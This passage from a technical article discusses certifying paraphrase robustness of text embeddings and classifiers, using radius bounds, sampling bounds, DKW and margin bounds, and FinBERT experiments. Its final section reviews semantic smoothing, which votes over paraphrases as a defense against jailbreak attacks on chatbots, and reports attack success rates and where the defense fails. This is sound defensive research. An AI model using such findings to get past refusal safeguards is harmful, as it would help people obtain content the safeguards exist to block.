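$$R(x)=\max_{x'\in G(x)}\|e(x')-e(x)\|_2 .$$

The intended use is a search engine that retrieves a document if the similarity $e(x)\cdot d$ exceeds a threshold, where $d$ is the document's embedding and all embeddings have length one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no listed rewording changes this similarity by more than $R(x)$. If the similarity differs from the threshold by more than $R(x)$, the search engine therefore makes the same decision for every rewording on the list. With $R(x)=0.35$, for example, a similarity 0.10 above the threshold is too close to certify. The proof checker Lean verifies the argument.

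For a single fixed classifier, running it on every listed text is simpler and gives an exact answer. The advantage of $R(x)$ is that one number covers every document, including any added later.

The certificate covers only the rewordings on the list. Adding another can raise $R(x)$ but never lower it, so a certificate may disappear as the list grows. The method also assumes that the listed texts mean the same as $x$, which Lean cannot check.

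George Koomullil, who developed the method, tested whether $R(x)$ helps predict the effect of unlisted paraphrases. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases for each of 209 short questions. Koomullil computed $R(x)$ from 70% of the paraphrases and used it to predict which of the rest would change the ten retrieved documents. The predictions had an F1 score of 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing changed the ten documents in 81% to 85% of cases, but paraphrases moved the embedding no more than $R(x)$ allowed whether or not they changed the documents.

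The choice of list also strongly affects the method's separate check that changes of meaning move the embedding further than harmless rewordings do. For short questions, one encoder passed 97% of the time when the harmless list contained hardly any paraphrasing, only changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and the changes of meaning were swapped names. It passed only 45% of the time when the harmless list contained full paraphrases and the changes of meaning altered a single attribute, such as a date.

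### Forty paraphrases without a flip

Random sampling can support a claim about texts that nobody has tested. Take a paraphrase generator, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that its rewording of $x$ flips the answer. The chance that $n$ independent paraphrases all leave the answer unchanged is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is below $\delta$ if $p$ is larger than $1-\delta^{1/n}$. After $n$ paraphrases without a flip, we can therefore say with confidence $1-\delta$ that

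$$p\ \le\ 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

| Paraphrases tested, none of which flips | Share of the generator's output that may still flip (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply this formula to inputs instead of paraphrases. If a search fails on all of 100 randomly chosen inputs, it would succeed on at most 3% of all inputs from the same source, again with 95% confidence. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to paraphrases of a single prompt, to check whether fine-tuning has made a language model less reliable.

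Wang and colleagues prove that the bound stays valid even if the tester checks the result after every paraphrase and stops at any time. Let $t$ be the first sample size at which seeing no flips would give a false bound. The chance of seeing no flips in the first $t$ paraphrases is $(1-p)^t$, which is less than $\delta$, and any later error also requires no flips in those $t$ paraphrases. With several generators, the weakest individual bound holds for all of them, and for any mixture of them, at the same confidence.

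If some paraphrases do flip, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a similar limit. Two flips among 40 paraphrases would raise the limit from 7.2% to about 15%. *Lumos* (2025) uses this method to certify language-model systems over a declared distribution of prompts.

The paraphrases must be independent draws from a generator whose settings stay fixed. Asking a model for 40 different paraphrases in one reply breaks this condition, and so does discarding near-duplicates. The paraphrases of financial sentences in the FinBERT experiments were filtered for near-duplicates, so the 7.2% figure would not strictly apply to a sentence whose predicted label stayed the same across 40 of them.

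Most importantly, the bound limits how often the generator's paraphrases flip the answer, not whether an adversary can find one that does. If 7.2% of the generator's output flips the answer, an adversary using the same generator will need about 14 tries on average. Wang and colleagues show that if the adversary uses another source of paraphrases, the bound rises by the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two sources assign to any set of texts. At a distance of 0.2, 7.2% becomes 27.2%. An adversary who always submits the same damaging paraphrase, one that the generator almost never writes, is at a distance of nearly 1, so the bound gives no protection. The test does not estimate this distance.

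### How dense must a search be?

In the linear model from the previous section, a search that finds no flip can also rule out flips for untested rewordings if the candidates are dense enough. In that model, $q$ numbers describe a rewording, its length is measured in the reference embedding, and a rewording within a budget of $\eta$ can change the score by at most $\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$.

Suppose that every point within distance $\eta-\rho$ of the original has a candidate within distance $\rho$. The most damaging of these points moves the score towards the boundary by $(\eta-\rho)\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$. Its nearest candidate is still within the budget $\eta$ and loses at most $\rho\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$ of that movement. At least one candidate therefore moves the score by

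$$(\eta-2\rho)\sqrt{\Sigma_w}.$$

If no candidate flips the answer, this amount must be smaller than the margin. The failed search then certifies a budget of $\eta-2\rho$ in the linear model. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\rho=0.05$, the certified budget is 0.4, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, compared with 0.875 for a budget of 0.5.

The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of rewording directions, $q$. In this example, the candidates must cover a ball of radius 0.45 with balls of radius 0.05. The large ball has $9^q$ times the volume of a small one, so the search needs at least $9^q$ candidates, which is 81 for two directions and about $3\times10^{30}$ for the 32 directions in the soft-token experiments. Certifying only half the budget would still take at least $3^{32}$ candidates, or about $2\times10^{15}$.

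Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also consider searching only along the direction that moves the score most for a given budget. This takes far fewer candidates, and in a truly linear model one candidate at the far end would be enough. But a language model can't write a sentence for a chosen point in embedding space. For the median sentence, the paraphrases left this direction completely uncovered up to a budget of about 0.35. At larger budgets, the widest gap between neighbouring candidates still took up about 83% of the interval.

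The search results for FinBERT are therefore hard to interpret. Even with all the paraphrases, the search found flips for only about 39% of the sentences, whereas the linear model built from the same paraphrases predicts flips for about 97%. Some of this difference may come from paraphrases that nobody generated, but some comes from the linear model, which overstates the effect real texts can have because it allows combinations of paraphrases that may not correspond to any real sentence. The experiment does not separate these causes.

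If we accept the reference embedding as a measure of meaning, at least 39% of these sentences have a paraphrase that flips the classifier's label. The true share could exceed the linear model's 97%, because that model includes only combinations of the paraphrases already found.

### From tested sentences to new ones

Other guarantees extend the results from a sample of sentences to new sentences from the same source. For each sentence, the linear model gives a flip budget. Plotting the share of sentences whose flip budget is below $\eta$ gives a curve that rises with $\eta$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that, with probability $1-\delta$, the curve for $n$ random sentences is everywhere within

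$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the curve for the whole source. For 190 sentences and 95% confidence, this is about $\pm0.10$. Narrowing the band to $\pm0.05$ would take 738 sentences.

The band covers only sampling error. Around the predicted 97%, it runs from about 87% to 100%, far above the 39% for which the search found flips. The two can differ this much because the band describes what the linear model would predict for new sentences, and more sentences would not make that model more accurate. In the soft-token version, the prediction at the largest budget was about 76%, with a band from 66% to 86%.

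Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also derive simpler bounds that replace each sentence's sensitivity with one high value for all of them. Choose $\Lambda$ so that $\Sigma_w$ exceeds it for at most a share $\beta$ of sentences. The share of sentences with a flip in the linear model is then at most

$$\Pr\big[\gamma<\eta\sqrt{\Lambda}\,\big]+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the ordinary margin. This is valid but can be very loose when sensitivities vary. Suppose $\sqrt\Lambda=10$, and consider a sentence with a margin of 0.5 and $\sqrt{\Sigma_w}=1$. Its flip budget is 0.5, but the bound counts it as vulnerable at any budget above 0.05.

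For FinBERT, with $\beta$ set to 10% or 25%, this bound reached 100% by a budget of about 0.2. A version using the worst-direction sensitivity $\lambda^*$ reached 100% almost immediately. No generated paraphrase was closer than about 0.25, so both bounds were useless at any budget large enough to include one.

### When the readout comes from the same data

The DKW band assumes that the readout was fixed before anyone drew the sample. This is true of FinBERT, but a developer who trains a readout on the same sentences might get one that looks robust on them by chance. A guarantee for such a readout has to hold for every readout the developer could have chosen.

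One such guarantee uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of yes/no rules is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Here each rule labels an input as vulnerable or not, and the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of coordinates in the target embedding. With FinBERT's 768 coordinates and 190 sentences, the error term would be about 5 if the theorem's unspecified constant were 1, which is useless for estimating a share between 0 and 1. With the same constant, an error of 0.1 would take more than a million sentences.

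A margin bound can give more information when most inputs are far from the boundary. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the true class. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define the adjusted margin as

$$m_\eta(x,y)=y\,\big(w^\top e_M(x)+b\big)-\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w(x)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary margin, which is negative if the classifier is wrong. The second is the most an adversary with budget $\eta$ can reduce the margin in the linear model. In the previous section's worked example, the text with a margin of 0.5 had $\Sigma_w=9.64$, and another had a margin of 0.3 and $\Sigma_w=1$. At a budget of 0.1, their adjusted margins are almost equal, at 0.19 and 0.20.

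The theorem bounds the share of new inputs whose adjusted margin is zero or negative, meaning that the readout already gets them wrong or the adversary can push them to the boundary. This share is at most the share of training inputs whose adjusted margin falls below a chosen buffer, plus a term for the flexibility of the readouts. A wider buffer shrinks the flexibility term but counts more training inputs as fragile. A flip rate counts a paraphrase that corrects a wrong answer as an attack, but this measure does not.

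Another version of the bound replaces the number of embedding coordinates with the total sensitivity over all directions, which helps if rewording moves the embedding in only a few directions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari report no values of these bounds for FinBERT. Even a small value would apply to the average input and the linear model, so it would not certify any particular sentence.

### Voting over paraphrases

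A system can also use paraphrases while it is running, by rewording each input in several ways and taking a vote on the results. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) do this for chatbots that should refuse harmful requests, in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Their system rewrites a prompt several times, using methods such as spelling correction, translation, summarizing and paraphrasing. The chatbot answers every version, a judge model labels each answer as a refusal or not, and the user receives an answer with the majority label.

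Masking and deletion votes have certificates, but Ji and colleagues support their method only with experiments. Certifying a changed text $x'$ would require showing that the random copies of $x$ and $x'$ have similar distributions, because a class's vote share can differ between the two texts by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) makes this argument for noise added to images. With two classes and a 90% vote share for $x$, the majority answer is the same for $x'$ if this distance is below 0.4.

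For masking and deletion, a short calculation bounds the distance for every allowed edit. A language model's paraphrases are too complicated for such a calculation, and sampling helps little because two samples may have no text in common even if they come from the same distribution. Without a bound on the distance, the vote certifies only the majority answer for $x$ itself. For example, if the classifier gives seven independent copies the same label, we can be 95% confident that it would give that label to at least 65% of all possible copies.

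*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a condition called distributional closedness that would solve this problem. It requires every paraphrase that the generator can produce from $x$ to lead to the same distribution of paraphrases as $x$. The distance is then zero, and all these wordings get the same vote. Xin and colleagues use the condition for a marginal guarantee that a set of possible answers contains the right one for a chosen share of questions, even if users reword the questions.

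A program that converted every sentence to one standard wording for its meaning would satisfy the condition, but building it would require solving the paraphrase problem first. A generator that tends to keep some of its input's words would not satisfy the condition, because a paraphrase with different words would lead to different copies.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proves a certificate for a method named Certified Semantic Smoothing. Despite its name, the method randomly drops tokens instead of rewording the prompt, and the proof covers replacements of a limited number of tokens, not paraphrases.

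Voting over paraphrases can help when an attack depends on exact wording, because rewriting disrupts the wording. It can't remove a harmful meaning, since a faithful paraphrase preserves it. This explanation fits the results of Ji and colleagues, who tested two attacks aimed at the defended system on Vicuna, an open chatbot, using 50 harmful requests. Voting over paraphrases lowered the attacks' success rates from 76% and 90% to 64% and 66%. Voting over summaries, which can drop part of a prompt, lowered them to 38% and 46%.

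Dropping content also makes the chatbot less useful. On ordinary requests, a judge model preferred the undefended chatbot's answers to a reference model's 86.9% of the time. This rate fell to 63.1% when the chatbot voted over summaries. Learning which rewrites to use for each prompt kept the rate at 84.4% and lowered the attack success rates to 34% and 42%.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reported that semantic smoothing gave no consistent protection across six open-weight models. The average attack success rate was 16.0% with smoothing and 13.3% without it.
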